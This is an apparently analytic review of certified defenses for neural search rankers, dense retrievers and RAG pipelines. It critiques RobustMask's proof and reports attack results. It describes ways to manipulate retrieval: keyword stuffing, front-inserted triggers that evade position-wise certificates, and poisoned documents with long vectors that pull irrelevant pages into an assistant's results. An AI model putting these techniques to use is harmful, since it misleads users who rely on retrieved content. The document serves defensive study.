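As in CertDR, the score gap at the cut-off must exceed the bound. With 41 words visible, certifying against even one altered word requires a gap of more than 0.71. The certificate is unlikely to hold without heavy masking, and even then it covers changes to only a few words.

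Images tolerate heavier masking than text. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, Levine and Feizi kept only 45 pixels per copy. Their smoothed classifier still recognized about 97% of the digits, and they certified more than half of the test images against any change to eight pixels. A digit remains legible with 94% of its pixels missing, but masking a 58-word passage that heavily would leave only three or four words.

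The guarantee also depends on the number of altered words rather than their share of the text. In an MS MARCO document of 1,129 words with 90% hidden, six altered words give a $\Delta$ of 0.47, about the same as in a passage. But an attacker who may change 10% of the document can alter 113 words, and practically every copy will show at least one of them.

More masking doesn't fully solve the problem, because it hides the evidence of relevance along with the attack. With six of 58 words visible, any three words are all missing from 72% of the copies, whether an attacker wrote them or they answer the query. Suppose replacing five words of the tenth document would lower its smoothed score to that of the eleventh. Five replacements can change a score by at most the $\Delta$ for five words, so the gap between the two scores can't be larger than that. If the documents are equally long, a certificate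 against five altered words is then impossible at any masking rate, because a document's lead has to depend on more words than the attacker may change.

### The extra factor in the printed theorem

The theorem in RobustMask is different from this bound. For an original text $x$ and a text $x'$ that differs from it in at most $R$ words, it reads

$$g(x') - g(x) < \alpha\,\beta\,\Delta, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\binom{T}{k}},$$

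where $\beta$ is an average score of the attacked text, and so at most 1. The factor $\alpha$ is the probability of drawing one particular masked copy. For 58 words with six kept there are 40,475,358 copies, so according to the theorem no edit whatever can raise the score by more than about 0.000000025.

A simple ranker refutes this. Suppose it scores 1 if the word "casino" is visible and 0 otherwise, so a passage without that word has a smoothed score of 0. If an attacker replaces all 58 words with "casino", every copy shows the word and the smoothed score rises to 1. Here $\beta$ and $\Delta$ are both 1, so the printed bound is one in 40 million, while the actual rise is 1. The printed bound also fails if the attacker replaces just one word with "casino". The new word is visible in 6/58 of the copies, so the score rises by 0.10, which equals the standard bound and is at least 40 million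 times the printed one.

The slip is in the last step of the proof. Before that, Liu and colleagues correctly bound the rise by a sum over the copies that show an altered word, with each copy's score multiplied by its probability $\alpha$. These probabilities add up to $\Delta$, so the sum equals $\beta\Delta$, but the last step multiplies by $\alpha$ a second time.

As written, the certification procedure would almost always succeed. It raises $R$ one word at a time until the score gap no longer covers $\alpha\beta\Delta$, and a gap of one millionth would be enough to certify a 58-word passage against a complete rewrite. The reported results are far weaker than that, so the experiments probably used a formula without $\alpha$.

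### The factor β

Removing $\alpha$ leaves $\beta\Delta$, which has a less obvious problem. The factor $\beta$ comes from RanMASK, a masking defense for text classifiers by Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023). Among the copies that show an altered position, $\beta$ is the share that gave the right answer before the attack. An attacker can't turn more right answers into wrong ones than there are, so RanMASK's theorem is correct that the right label can lose at most $\beta\Delta$.

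An attacker on a ranker wants to raise a score, so the possible damage depends on how far the score is below 1. If the affected copies averaged 0.05 before the attack, they could average 1 after it, which would raise the score by $0.95\Delta$. Liu and colleagues define $\beta$ as the average after the attack, so $\beta\Delta$ is a valid bound. But the defender doesn't know this average in advance, and a guarantee against every attack has to allow for the attacker pushing it to 1. That means setting $\beta$ to 1, which gives the standard bound again.

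RobustMask instead estimates $\beta$ by sampling. Its algorithm draws random positions for the altered words and averages the scores of masked copies in which at least one of those positions is visible. It never puts new words in those positions. Liu and colleagues checked the estimate on 100 triplets of a query and two documents, and found it almost identical to the model's ordinary smoothed output once enough words were altered. They therefore use the smoothed score in place of $\beta$.

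The agreement follows from symmetry, so it is not evidence about attacks. Random positions are equally likely to fall on any word, so averaging over them gives the ordinary average over all masked copies, however many words are assumed to have changed. For a document with a smoothed score of 0.05, the estimate is about 0.05, and the resulting bound is one twentieth the size of a sound one. Low-scoring documents, which have the most to gain, get the smallest bounds.

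Zeng and colleagues take the same shortcut for classifiers, as does *MaskPure* (2024), a later masking defense. There too it can produce false certificates, because an attacker chooses which words to change. Suppose each masked copy of a ten-word film review keeps three words, and the classifier is right on every copy that shows the word "love" and on 70% of the copies that hide it, or 79% overall. An attacker replaces "love" with a word that makes the classifier wrong on every copy that shows it. The share of right answers falls to 49%, and the majority vote becomes wrong. With the shortcut, $\beta$ is 0.79 and $\Delta$ is 0.3, so the guaranteed share is $0.79 - 0.79 \times 0.3 \approx 0.55$, and the review is falsely certified against one-word changes. The standard bound gives $0.79 - 0.3 = 0.49$, which is below one half, so the review correctly gets no certificate.

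### What remains proved

As of January 2026, Liu and colleagues had not corrected either point in their preprint. It had only one version, dated December 29, 2025, and it refers to its appendix only for further results.

The method can still provide a certificate. When a ranker with scores between 0 and 1 is smoothed by random masking, changing $R$ words of a document can raise its smoothed score by at most $\Delta$. If the gap between the smoothed scores at positions $K$ and $K+1$ is larger than the largest $\Delta$ of any document ranked below $K$, changing $R$ words in one of those documents cannot move it into the top $K$. For a fixed masking rate, the shortest document usually has the largest $\Delta$.

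The certificates that Liu and colleagues report don't have this backing, and there are two gaps besides $\alpha$ and $\beta$. One is that RobustMask's printed algorithm compares the sample averages directly, without subtracting a margin for sampling error, so its certificates have no stated probability of error. Levine and Feizi subtract such a margin before they issue a certificate, and Zeng and colleagues do the same with 5,000 copies at 95% confidence.

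The other concerns which documents the test covers. In the experiments, a query's certified radius is the largest number of altered words for which the masked model still rates the document at $K$ as more relevant than the one at $K+1$. If this comparison is a vote over masked copies, the result may not hold for documents further down. Suppose the tenth document scores 0.6 on every copy and the eleventh 0.5 on every copy, so the tenth wins every comparison. The twelfth scores 1 on 45% of its copies and 0 on the rest. Its average of 0.45 puts it below the eleventh, but it already beats the tenth in 45% of comparisons, and one altered word might give it a majority. A sound version would either check every lower document or use the averages throughout.

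### Certified queries and ordinary search quality

Liu and colleagues measured the certified robust query percentage (CRQ) on MS MARCO passages and TREC Deep Learning 2019, for cut-offs of 1, 3, 5 and 10. On both collections, CRQ falls as the masking rate rises, while the average certified radius grows. Masking more words lowers $\Delta$, so a certified query can tolerate more changes. But it also leaves the ranker fewer words to score, which brings the scores closer together, so fewer queries can be certified.

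RobustMask reports certifying over 20% of candidate documents within the top ten against changes to up to 30% of their content, which is 17 words in an average passage. With six words visible, the standard bound would require a gap of more than 0.89 between two neighboring scores, on a scale that ends at 1. A majority vote would do no better, because it can't certify anything when $\Delta$ is one half or more. With 17 altered words, $\Delta$ is already that large if the ranker sees just two words of the passage at a time. The shortcut for $\beta$ could easily explain how RobustMask still gets its result. For example, if the lower document scores 0.1, the required gap shrinks from 0.89 to 0.089.

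Zeng and colleagues' results for classifiers are a useful comparison, although they also rely on the shortcut. On news articles, with 90% of the words hidden, they certified more than half of the texts against five altered words, or about 11% of the text, with an accuracy of 91.1%. On short film reviews they reached only two words, and they had to hide at least 70% of the text to do so, which lowered accuracy by roughly nine points. They couldn't train a usable classifier with 90% hidden, because the sentiment of a review often depends on one or two words. Ranking may have the same problem when a passage matches a query in a single phrase.

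The evidence on ordinary search quality is more favorable to RobustMask, at least for moderate masking:

| Ranker | MS MARCO MRR@10 | MS MARCO nDCG@10 | TREC MRR@10 | TREC nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairLM, no defense | 0.343 | 0.404 | 0.857 | 0.712 |
| RobustMask, 30% hidden | 0.340 | 0.402 | 0.845 | 0.717 |
| RobustMask, 60% hidden | 0.341 | 0.403 | 0.836 | 0.715 |
| CertDR | 0.319 | 0.369 | 0.774 | 0.661 |

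The loss is close to zero on MS MARCO, and on TREC it appears only in MRR@10. Averaging helps keep it small because, with 60% of the words hidden, each word is still visible in about 40% of the copies, so the ensemble covers the entire passage. The ensemble doesn't seem to need many copies, since MRR@10 on TREC hardly changed between 50, 100 and 200. Even 50 copies require 50 times as many network runs, but Liu and colleagues consider the overhead low because the ranker is small and the copies can run in parallel.

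The comparison with CertDR is less clear-cut than it appears in the table. At these masking rates, one altered word allows a shift of 0.40 or 0.71, so the settings that give good search quality are poor for a sound certificate. The table has no row for a masking rate of 90%, which leaves six of 58 words visible. At that rate, two particular words appear together in only about one copy in 110, and the ranker can learn little from phrases or word order.

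### Results against four attacks

Liu and colleagues also ran four known attacks on the TREC queries. Query+ is keyword stuffing. Collision generates text that the ranker scores as relevant although it has a different meaning. PAT is the trigger attack from *Order-Disorder*, and PRADA swaps synonyms. Two of the defenses are forms of adversarial training. PGD training perturbs the word vectors, and PAT training uses examples of the PAT attack. The second target, BGE, is a widely used dense retriever.

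| Attack success, top 10 (%) | Query+ | Collision | PAT | PRADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no defense | 92.9 | 51.2 | 29.3 | 78.6 |
| BERT, PGD training | 73.8 | 75.6 | 31.7 | 38.1 |
| BERT, PAT training | 57.1 | 43.9 | 26.8 | 31.0 |
| BERT, RobustMask 30% | 64.3 | 31.7 | 12.2 | 38.1 |
| BERT, RobustMask 60% | 33.3 | 22.0 | 14.6 | 33.3 |
| BERT, RobustMask 90% | 11.9 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 23.8 |
| BGE, no defense | 97.6 | 68.3 | 31.7 | 35.7 |
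| BGE, RobustMask 30% | 83.3 | 36.9 | 4.9 | 21.9 |
| BGE, RobustMask 60% | 14.3 | 4.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| BGE, RobustMask 90% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The accompanying discussion treats these numbers as attack success rates and puts Query+ against BERT at 90%. The original caption calls them the "defense success rate", which can't be right, because undefended BERT would then be the best defense against keyword stuffing and the most heavily masked BGE would stop nothing. The discussion doesn't define success precisely, but a remark about how well PAT reverses neighboring positions suggests that the attacked document had to overtake the one at the cut-off, here tenth place.

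On this reading, masking helps a great deal, and more masking generally helps more because more copies hide all of the attacker's words. If keyword stuffing adds three query words to a 58-word passage, 2% of the copies hide all three when the defense masks 30% of the text, and 72% do when it masks 90%. A second table, for the top 20, has the same pattern with weaker effects on BERT, where keyword stuffing still succeeds in 38.1% of cases at the highest masking rate. Adversarial training is a closer competitor against PRADA, where PAT training (31.0%) did slightly better than RobustMask with 30% or 60% masking.

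The samples are small, however. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of 1/41 or 1/42, so each is probably based on about 42 attempts, and the difference between 12.2% and 14.6% is a single document. Zero successes in 42 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. A ranker that ignored the text altogether would also resist every attack. The results on ordinary search quality include neither BGE with masking nor BERT at 90%, so the perfect row for BGE may reflect a ranker that no longer distinguishes documents very well.

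Random masking can also defeat an attack by confusing its search. PRADA keeps a synonym only if the document moves up, and a ranker whose scores fluctuate from run to run gives it misleading feedback. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) found signs of this in classifiers. A model trained on random masks resisted attacks best with a single masked copy and became more vulnerable when it averaged over more copies, although averaging should have made it steadier. The paper concludes that most of the apparent robustness came from obscuring the information available to the attacker. Zeng and colleagues saw a similar effect. With identical masking, accuracy under one attack was 55.1% when the classifier took a vote across the copies and 42.7% when it averaged their raw outputs, which give a step-by-step search more information. Liu and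 colleagues don't report a test with an attacker who adapts to the masking, for instance by averaging over many queries or by repeating the important words.

### When inserted words move the rest

Of the four attacks, only PRADA replaces words in place. The other three add a trigger to the start of the document. To turn this addition into a replacement, Liu and colleagues cut the same number of words from the end, which keeps the length the same. They limit the added text to 5% of the document's length, or about three words for a 58-word passage.

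RobustMask's proof compares the two texts position by position, though, and a trigger at the front shifts every word after it. If an attacker puts "eggs" before "boil the eggs for ten minutes" and drops the last word, the result is "eggs boil the eggs for ten". Five of the six original words remain in the same order, but every position holds a different word. In the 58-word passage, three new words at the front change every position except where a word happens to recur three places later, so the proof counts nearly 58 changed words instead of three. Once more than 52 positions differ, any copy with six visible words must show at least one of them, so $\Delta$ is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

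The certificate thus covers a phrase that an attacker writes over existing words, including the last few words of a passage. It does not cover a phrase inserted at the front or, for the same reason, deletion of the first word. The success rates for Query+, Collision and PAT are ordinary test results, not certified by any $\Delta$ below 1.

The placeholders cause part of this problem. If the defense deleted the hidden words instead of replacing them with placeholders, a copy of the edited passage that left out the three new words would match a copy of the original that left out its last three. The two passages would share 72% of their copies, and $\Delta$ would be 0.28, as it is for three ordinary replacements. But the ranker could no longer tell where words were missing, and BERT's training in filling gaps would help less.

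*Text-CRS*, by Zhang and colleagues, already certifies classifiers against insertion, as well as substitution, deletion and reordering. It lists RanMASK among the methods that cover only substitution. *Text-CRS* pads short texts at the end and cuts long ones so that all have the same length. It then describes each edit as a rearrangement of positions combined with a change to the word vectors. An insertion moves a padding symbol forward and gives it a new vector, while the words after it shift by one place and keep their vectors.

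Text-CRS uses a different kind of random noise for each type of edit. It shuffles positions to cover reordering, randomly sets word vectors to zero for deletion, and adds Gaussian noise to the vectors for insertion, because an inserted word can be almost anything. For substitution, it uses a distribution that favors close synonyms. The certificate against insertion also applies to the other three edits. Zhang and colleagues report an average certified accuracy of 81.7% on news articles, Amazon reviews and film reviews, across five types of attack.

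A ranking version would have to bound a score instead of a label, and its noise might do more damage. Reordering the words of a news article usually leaves its topic unchanged, but it can turn a passage about flights from Paris to Rome into one about flights from Rome to Paris.

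## Certified radii for embedding search

CertDR and RobustMask bound how much an edit can raise a ranker's score, but a certificate for a dense retriever has to bound how far an edit can move a vector. Most certificates for nearest-neighbor search over vectors come from image retrieval, where the attacker makes small changes to the pixels. They usually give a certified radius, measured as the L2 norm of those changes.

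### RetrievalGuard

*RetrievalGuard* (Wu, Zhang and Huang, 2022) introduced the first such certificate for image search. A user submits a product photo, and the search succeeds if the nearest image in the collection shows the same product. The attacker may alter the query photo but not the collection.

The certificate compares two distances. If $h$ is the network that turns images into vectors, the margin of a query $x$ is

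$$d(x;h) = \min_{y\ \text{wrong}} \lVert h(x)-h(y)\rVert \;-\; \min_{y\ \text{right}} \lVert h(x)-h(y)\rVert,$$

where the right images show the same product as the query. If the nearest right image is 0.5 away and the nearest wrong one 0.9, the margin is 0.4. Moving the query's vector can lengthen the distance to the right image and shorten the distance to the wrong one at the same time. The result is therefore safe only while the vector moves by less than half the margin, or 0.2.

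An ordinary deep network gives no useful limit on how far a small change in the pixels can move the vector. RetrievalGuard therefore uses the average vector over noisy copies of the image, $g(x) = \mathbb{E}[h(x+z)]$, where $z$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on every pixel value. As with other forms of randomized smoothing, a small change to the input can move this average only so far:

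$$\lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert \le 2F\left(2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert}{2\sigma}\right)-1\right).$$

Here $F$ is the greatest length that a vector from $h$ can have, and $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Setting the right-hand side equal to half the margin and solving for the distance gives the certified radius

$$r = 2\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac12 + \frac{d(x;g)}{8F}\right),$$

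with the margin now measured between averaged vectors. For vectors of length 1, a margin of 0.4 and $\sigma = 1$, the radius is 0.25.

The formula also caps the radius at about $1.35\sigma$, because two vectors of length at most 1 are at most 2 apart and the margin therefore can't exceed 2. At the strongest noise in the experiments, $\sigma = 1$, the largest possible radius is about 1.35. That is too small to cover turning a single pixel from black to white, a distance of 1.73 when each of the three color values runs from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a photo of 224 by 224 pixels, a distance of 1.35 changes each value by less than one of the usual 255 brightness steps.

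Wu, Zhang and Huang tested the method on three image collections, mainly Online Products, which has about 120,000 photos. As with CertDR, training the network on noisy inputs improved the results at every noise level. With stronger noise, the method certified larger radii but for fewer queries, and it preserved fewer correct results.

The method subtracts an allowance for sampling error from the measured margin. With 128-dimensional vectors and 99% confidence, this allowance is 0.22 for 10,000 noisy copies and 0.07 for 100,000. Subtracting it removed the certificate from 14% of queries at 10,000 copies and from about 4% at 100,000. Processing one image with 100,000 copies took about three minutes on a graphics card.

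### Feature-Space Smoothing and near-identical captions

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, certify a search that takes a photo as the query and returns the best-matching caption. They also average over Gaussian noise, but they measure how stable each particular photo's vector is instead of relying only on the worst case. Their stability score is

$$\hat S(x) = \tfrac12\left(1 + \mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(f(x+z),\, f(x)\big)\big]\right),$$

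where $f$ is the image encoder and $z$ the noise. A score of 1 means that noise doesn't turn the vector at all. For an attack of size $\epsilon$, the cosine between the attacked photo's averaged vector and the original vector is at least $2\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\hat S(x)) - \epsilon/\sigma) - 1$, provided that this number is positive.

The next step is to find how far the vector may turn before another caption wins. Let $a_y$ be the photo's similarity to the winning caption, $a_k$ its similarity to a rival, and $\rho$ the similarity between the two captions. The photo's vector reaches the boundary between the captions when its cosine with the original falls to

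$$\gamma = \sqrt{1-\frac{(a_y-a_k)^2}{2(1-\rho)}}.$$

The rival with the largest $\gamma$ determines the certified radius:

$$R = \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(\hat S(x)) - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1+\gamma}{2}\right)\right).$$

Suppose a photo of a dog on a beach has a stability score of 0.97 at $\sigma = 0.25$. The photo scores 0.80 with the caption "a dog on a beach" and 0.20 with "a bowl of soup", and the captions have a similarity of 0.30. Then $\gamma$ is 0.86 and the radius is 0.10. Adding the caption "a dog on the beach", which scores 0.79 and has a similarity of 0.98 with the first caption, raises $\gamma$ to 0.9987. The formula then gives a radius of −0.34, so there is no certificate. To get a positive radius, the photo would need a stability score above 0.9993. If the two dog captions scored the same, no stability score would be high enough.

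In this example the certificate fails because of a harmless swap. RetrievalGuard avoids the problem by counting every image of the right product as correct, but that requires labels. A web collection contains many near-copies of the same passage, usually without labels that group them.

Xia and colleagues found the same effect in experiments. To make the encoder more stable, they added a small network that removes noise from the image and another that corrects the resulting vector. With both networks and $\sigma = 0.5$, the SigLIP 2 encoder reached a certified accuracy of 81.3% on ImageNet classification against changes of size 0.50. It reached only 7.1% on COCO, a collection of everyday photos with captions, which they attribute to the many overlapping captions. The table shows the share of COCO photos whose first caption was both correct and certified. Without smoothing or attacks, the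 first caption was correct for 67.7% of photos.

| Noise σ | Size 0 | Size 0.125 | Size 0.25 | Size 0.375 | Size 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 65.4 | 32.4 | 29.2 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| 0.25 | 60.1 | 27.3 | 20.6 | 16.3 | 16.0 |
| 0.50 | 43.9 | 13.0 | 10.5 | 8.7 | 7.1 |

The 16.0% in the middle row looks too high. With the same encoder and noise level, no ImageNet photo had a guaranteed cosine above 0.5 at size 0.50. If COCO photos are similar, certifying one at this size requires a $\gamma$ below 0.5, so the winning caption must lead every rival by more than 87% of the distance between the two captions' vectors. Even a photo whose vector matched its caption's exactly would lead by at most 71% of that distance, unless the two captions had a negative similarity.

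### Beyond the first result

The certificates above protect only the top result, although Xia and colleagues also report top-5 figures. In *Certified Defense for Content Based Image Retrieval*, Kakizaki, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2023) instead guarantee that an image at any position moves by no more than a chosen number of places. The attacker may alter the query or the images in the collection, even every image at once. The guarantee covers attacks that push a top result down, which CertDR's definition does not.

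The method computes the smallest and largest distance each image could have from the query after an attack, then counts how many other images could be closer than a given image and how many must be. Suppose three images have the ranges 0.20–0.40, 0.35–0.60 and 0.70–0.90. The second could rank above the first, because their ranges overlap, but the third can't rank above the second. The second image therefore ranks first or second after any attack within the budget.

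The original version gets these ranges from interval bound propagation. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Certified Defenses for Content-Based Image Retrieval*, the extended 2025 version, reports that this worked only on tiny images with a six-layer network, and only after special training to keep the ranges narrow. On bird photos with a deeper network, the training collapsed and the network gave every image the same vector. The same weakness made the technique useless on BERT.

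The extended version therefore adds a smoothed distance, the average of half the distance over noisy copies. An attack of size $\epsilon$ can change a smoothed distance $s$ to anything between $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(s)-\epsilon/\sigma)$ and $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(s)+\epsilon/\sigma)$. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.25$, for example, a smoothed distance of 0.30 can change to anything between 0.22 and 0.39. This works on full-size photos but requires many network runs. With 100,000 noisy copies and 1,000 images in the collection, certifying takes 101,000 runs against an altered query and 100,000,001 against altered images.

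### From pixels to words

Some of this carries over to text easily. If a retriever ranks by inner product, the score of a passage's averaged vector equals the average of the individual vectors' scores, for every query. An operator could therefore compute and store one averaged vector per passage, whereas a smoothed cross-encoder has to repeat its runs for each new query. But at RetrievalGuard's three minutes per item, computing these vectors for the 8.8 million MS MARCO passages would take one graphics card about 50 years.

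The margin argument also gives a larger certified radius when the attacker edits a single passage and the query stays fixed. Only that passage's distance to the query changes, so its vector may move by the whole margin instead of half.

In images, a small radius covers changes that people can't see, because pixel values can change by tiny amounts. Words can't be changed this gradually. Replacing one word can move a passage's vector a little or a lot, and an ordinary encoder doesn't limit how far. A guarantee that the results stay the same while the vector moves by less than 0.1 therefore doesn't establish which edits are safe.

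One way around this is to add the noise earlier, to the word vectors that the encoder takes as input. The list of words is finite, so the defender can check whether the distance between any word and its substitute lies within the radius. But the noise then has to hide the difference between the two words. At the edge of RetrievalGuard's radius, even an ideal observer who saw one noisy copy could tell the original input from the altered one with a probability of only $\tfrac12 + d/8F$, which is 52.5% for vectors of length 1 and a margin of 0.2. Hiding a faint pattern in a photo this well is acceptable, but hiding the difference between "Paris" and "Rome" removes information that a retriever needs.

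Work on text classifiers has the same gap between vectors and words. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) certifies a simple classifier of toxic comments against small shifts in every coordinate of the input vectors, but needs a separate calibration to relate the size of those shifts to edits in the text. *S-GBT* (2026) starts from words instead, and aims to certify that a classifier's label stays the same under any combination of swaps from listed synonym sets. But the label can stay the same even if the vectors inside the network move a long way, so such a result doesn't limit how far a retriever's output can move.

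*MEMSAD* (2026), which deals with poisoned memories in AI agents, fills in the missing step for a text retriever by assuming that no single synonym swap moves a text's vector by more than $\varepsilon$. Then $r$ swaps move the vector by at most $r\varepsilon$, and its similarity to a query vector of length 1 changes by no more than that. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, ten swaps could change the similarity by up to 0.20. This calculation requires the assumption to hold for every intermediate text the attacker could produce, not only for the original. *MEMSAD* takes $\varepsilon$ to be close to zero for encoders trained on paraphrases, but doesn't derive a value from the network.

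### A declared list of paraphrases

Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, replaces the general assumption with a finite list of rewordings that should not change the query's meaning. The operator writes this list, converts each rewording into a vector, and records the largest distance $R$ from the original query's vector. Since document vectors have length 1, no listed rewording can change any document's similarity to the query by more than $R$. Koomullil checked this step in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

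The certificate then labels a document "in" if its similarity is more than $2R$ above the retrieval threshold, "out" if it is more than $2R$ below, and "maybe" otherwise. Koomullil gives the example of a synonym that moves a query's vector by 0.35. With a threshold of 0.5, a document would need a similarity above 1.2 to be "in", which is impossible, or below −0.2 to be "out", so almost everything would be a "maybe". The theorem itself requires a gap of only $R$, but a document would still need a similarity above 0.85 to be "in".

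The operator could also run a search for each listed rewording and compare the results, but the bound holds for every document vector, including those of documents added later. It doesn't cover rewordings outside the list. It also applies to changes to the query, whereas the attackers in PRADA and similar work edit documents. The same calculation would work for a list of edited passages, but an attacker wouldn't be limited to that list.

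Koomullil tested the approach on 209 short questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark. GPT-5 wrote 25 paraphrases of each question and 15 edits that changed its meaning, and three other language models checked them. The first test was whether every meaning-changing edit moved the question's vector further than every paraphrase did. It held for 30% of questions with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and 20% with an open model, far below the targets of 80% and 60% set in advance. Inserting "not" changes one word of a short question, while a faithful paraphrase may change most of them. On 64 paragraphs of about 110 tokens, the rates were 100% and 98%.

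The bound needs only $R$, so that test doesn't affect its validity. The more relevant test used 70% of the paraphrases to calculate $R$, then used $R$ to predict whether the remaining 30% would change the ten retrieved documents. The top ten changed for 81% to 85% of question-paraphrase pairs. The predictions had an F1 score of 0.131 against a target of 0.65, where F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. On the longer paragraphs, the top ten still changed in 63% to 73% of cases, and F1 stayed below 0.15. Koomullil concludes that the bound is too loose to predict such changes.

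The same split shows why $R$ may not extend to unlisted paraphrases. If the split is random, the paraphrase that moves the vector furthest has a 30% chance of being held back. So for about three questions in ten, $R$ would be too small to cover the held-back paraphrases, even though they come from the same language model, which, unlike an attacker, was not looking for the worst case.

### The search for a word-level certificate

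Two arXiv searches, one limited to papers from 2025 onward, found no sound certificate that protects a dense text retriever against word changes. The closest results, by Wu and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, certify rankers, although Liu and colleagues also ran attacks on the dense retriever BGE with masking. A certificate for dense retrievers may exist outside arXiv or under a different description.

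The lack of one is probably not due to a missing proof, since the standard masking bound extends easily to vectors. Suppose the retriever averages a passage's vector over masked copies with six of 58 words visible. Changing one word then affects 10.3% of the copies. Each affected copy's similarity to the query can rise by at most 2, from −1 to 1, so the average rises by at most 0.21. This holds for any encoder with vectors of length 1. But 0.21 is a large lead for one passage over the next, and such heavy masking may leave the retriever too little text to work with. RAGPart instead averages the vectors of a document's fragments, so that each vector comes from readable text.

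## RAGPart: splitting documents and voting

RAGPart appeared in December 2025, the same month as RobustMask. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who adds text, the poison, to an irrelevant document so that a dense retriever returns it for a chosen query. A seller might do this to a product page so that a shop's assistant finds it for unrelated requests. The defense does not address a page that is on topic but false, such as one that gives Berlin as the capital of France. It works only on the retriever, because Pathmanathan and colleagues think that defenses like RobustRAG, which run the language model several times per question, need too much computation and rely on overly strong assumptions.

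### Fragments, groups and votes

RAGPart cuts each document into $N$ fragments, and the retriever turns each fragment into a vector. It then forms every group of $k$ fragments and averages the vectors in each group. With five fragments and groups of three, a document gets ten averaged vectors. Each goes into a separate index, together with the matching vectors of the other documents. For every query, RAGPart searches all ten indexes and gets ten lists of $p$ documents. It returns the $p$ documents that appear in the most lists.

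RAGPart can only work if a fragment's vector resembles the whole document's. Contriever's training encourages this because it treats a random excerpt and the full document as a matching pair. Pathmanathan and colleagues report that other dense retrievers behave similarly.

The RAGPart paper compares the method with a plain version that joins the text of the $k$ fragments first and then computes one vector for the joined text. In the plain version, the encoder reads the poison together with the other fragments, and the attacker designed the poison to pull the vector of this kind of longer text toward the query. In RAGPart, the encoder reads the poisoned fragment alone, and its vector makes up only a third of the average for a group of three. RAGPart also needs less computation. With five fragments and groups of three, the encoder reads each fragment once, compared with six times in the plain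 version.

### Counting the spoiled groups

A group is spoiled if its vector brings a poisoned document into a list where it doesn't belong. Let $x$ be the number of spoiled groups. In the worst case, the poisoned document always replaces the same clean document. This clean document then appears in $\binom{N}{k}-x$ lists and the poisoned one in $x$, so the clean document is in more lists if $x$ is less than half of $\binom{N}{k}$.

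In the plain version, a single poisoned fragment is enough to spoil a group. If $n_p$ of the fragments contain poison, $\binom{N-n_p}{k}$ groups avoid it, and the condition is

$$\binom{N}{k}-\binom{N-n_p}{k} < \frac12\binom{N}{k}.$$

For RAGPart, Pathmanathan and colleagues assume that a group with only one poisoned fragment is harmless. There are $n_p\binom{N-n_p}{k-1}$ such groups, since each combines one of the poisoned fragments with $k-1$ clean ones. Together with the groups that avoid the poison, they must make up more than half of all groups, which is a weaker condition:

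$$n_p\binom{N-n_p}{k-1}+\binom{N-n_p}{k} > \frac12\binom{N}{k}.$$

If a document is split into five fragments, combined in groups of three, and fragments 1 and 2 are poisoned, only one of the ten groups (3-4-5) contains no poison. The plain version therefore has nine spoiled groups and fails the condition, which requires fewer than five. RAGPart does not count the six groups with only one poisoned fragment as spoiled, so it has three spoiled groups (1-2-3, 1-2-4 and 1-2-5) and meets the condition. With two poisoned fragments and groups of three, the plain version needs at least eleven fragments per document to meet the condition.

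Both conditions also assume that, without an attack, all the searches return the same $p$ documents. If they don't, RAGPart can return a poisoned document that appears in very few lists. Suppose nine documents appear in all ten lists, while the tenth place goes to five different documents, twice each. A poisoned document that takes this place in three lists appears more often than any of the five, so RAGPart returns it even though the condition holds.

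The experiments suggest that such disagreement is common. Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried an intersection rule, which keeps only the documents that appear in every list. If the lists agreed, this rule and the vote would return the same documents. But on a collection of financial texts, RAGPart found a correct document for 39% of queries with the vote and 22% with the intersection rule, averaged over four retrievers.

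### Is one poisoned fragment harmless?

Suppose the retriever ranks by inner product, so that averaging vectors averages their scores. Let $\tau$ be the score a document needs to enter a list, and let the clean fragments of the poisoned document each score $c$. One poisoned fragment with score $a$ is then enough to spoil its group if

$$a > k\tau-(k-1)c.$$

With $k=3$, $\tau=0.8$ and $c=0.2$, a single poisoned fragment must score above 2.0 to bring its group's average above $\tau$. One fragment that scores 1.5 is not enough, because the average is only 0.63, but two such fragments raise it to 1.07. An attacker who can produce a fragment that scores 2.3 needs only one.

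Whether an attacker can do so depends on the encoder. The inner product grows with the length of the vector, which RAGPart does not limit. The claim that one poisoned fragment is harmless is therefore an observation about typical poisons, and the counting condition does not guarantee robustness against an attacker who can produce a very long vector. Pathmanathan and colleagues reply that such vectors are hard to produce and that an operator could detect them as anomalies.

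The first part of this reply is doubtful for Contriever, one of the retrievers they tested. The passages that Zhong and colleagues planted against it had vectors far longer than those of ordinary Wikipedia passages. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) also found that retrievers that use the inner product were more vulnerable than those that use cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, and that Contriever was unusually vulnerable.

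The second part has better support. When Zhong and colleagues capped the length of all passage vectors at 1.75, their attack's success rate on Contriever fell from 99.4% to 0.6%. The share of ordinary queries with a correct passage in the top 20 fell only from 56.7% to 53.4%.

A limit on vector length would also let an operator check the assumption for each document. If query and fragment vectors have length 1, no fragment can score above 1, and in the example above a single poisoned fragment is provably harmless. But this depends on the gap between the scores. With $\tau=0.78$ and $c=0.70$, a single poisoned fragment can succeed by scoring above 0.94.

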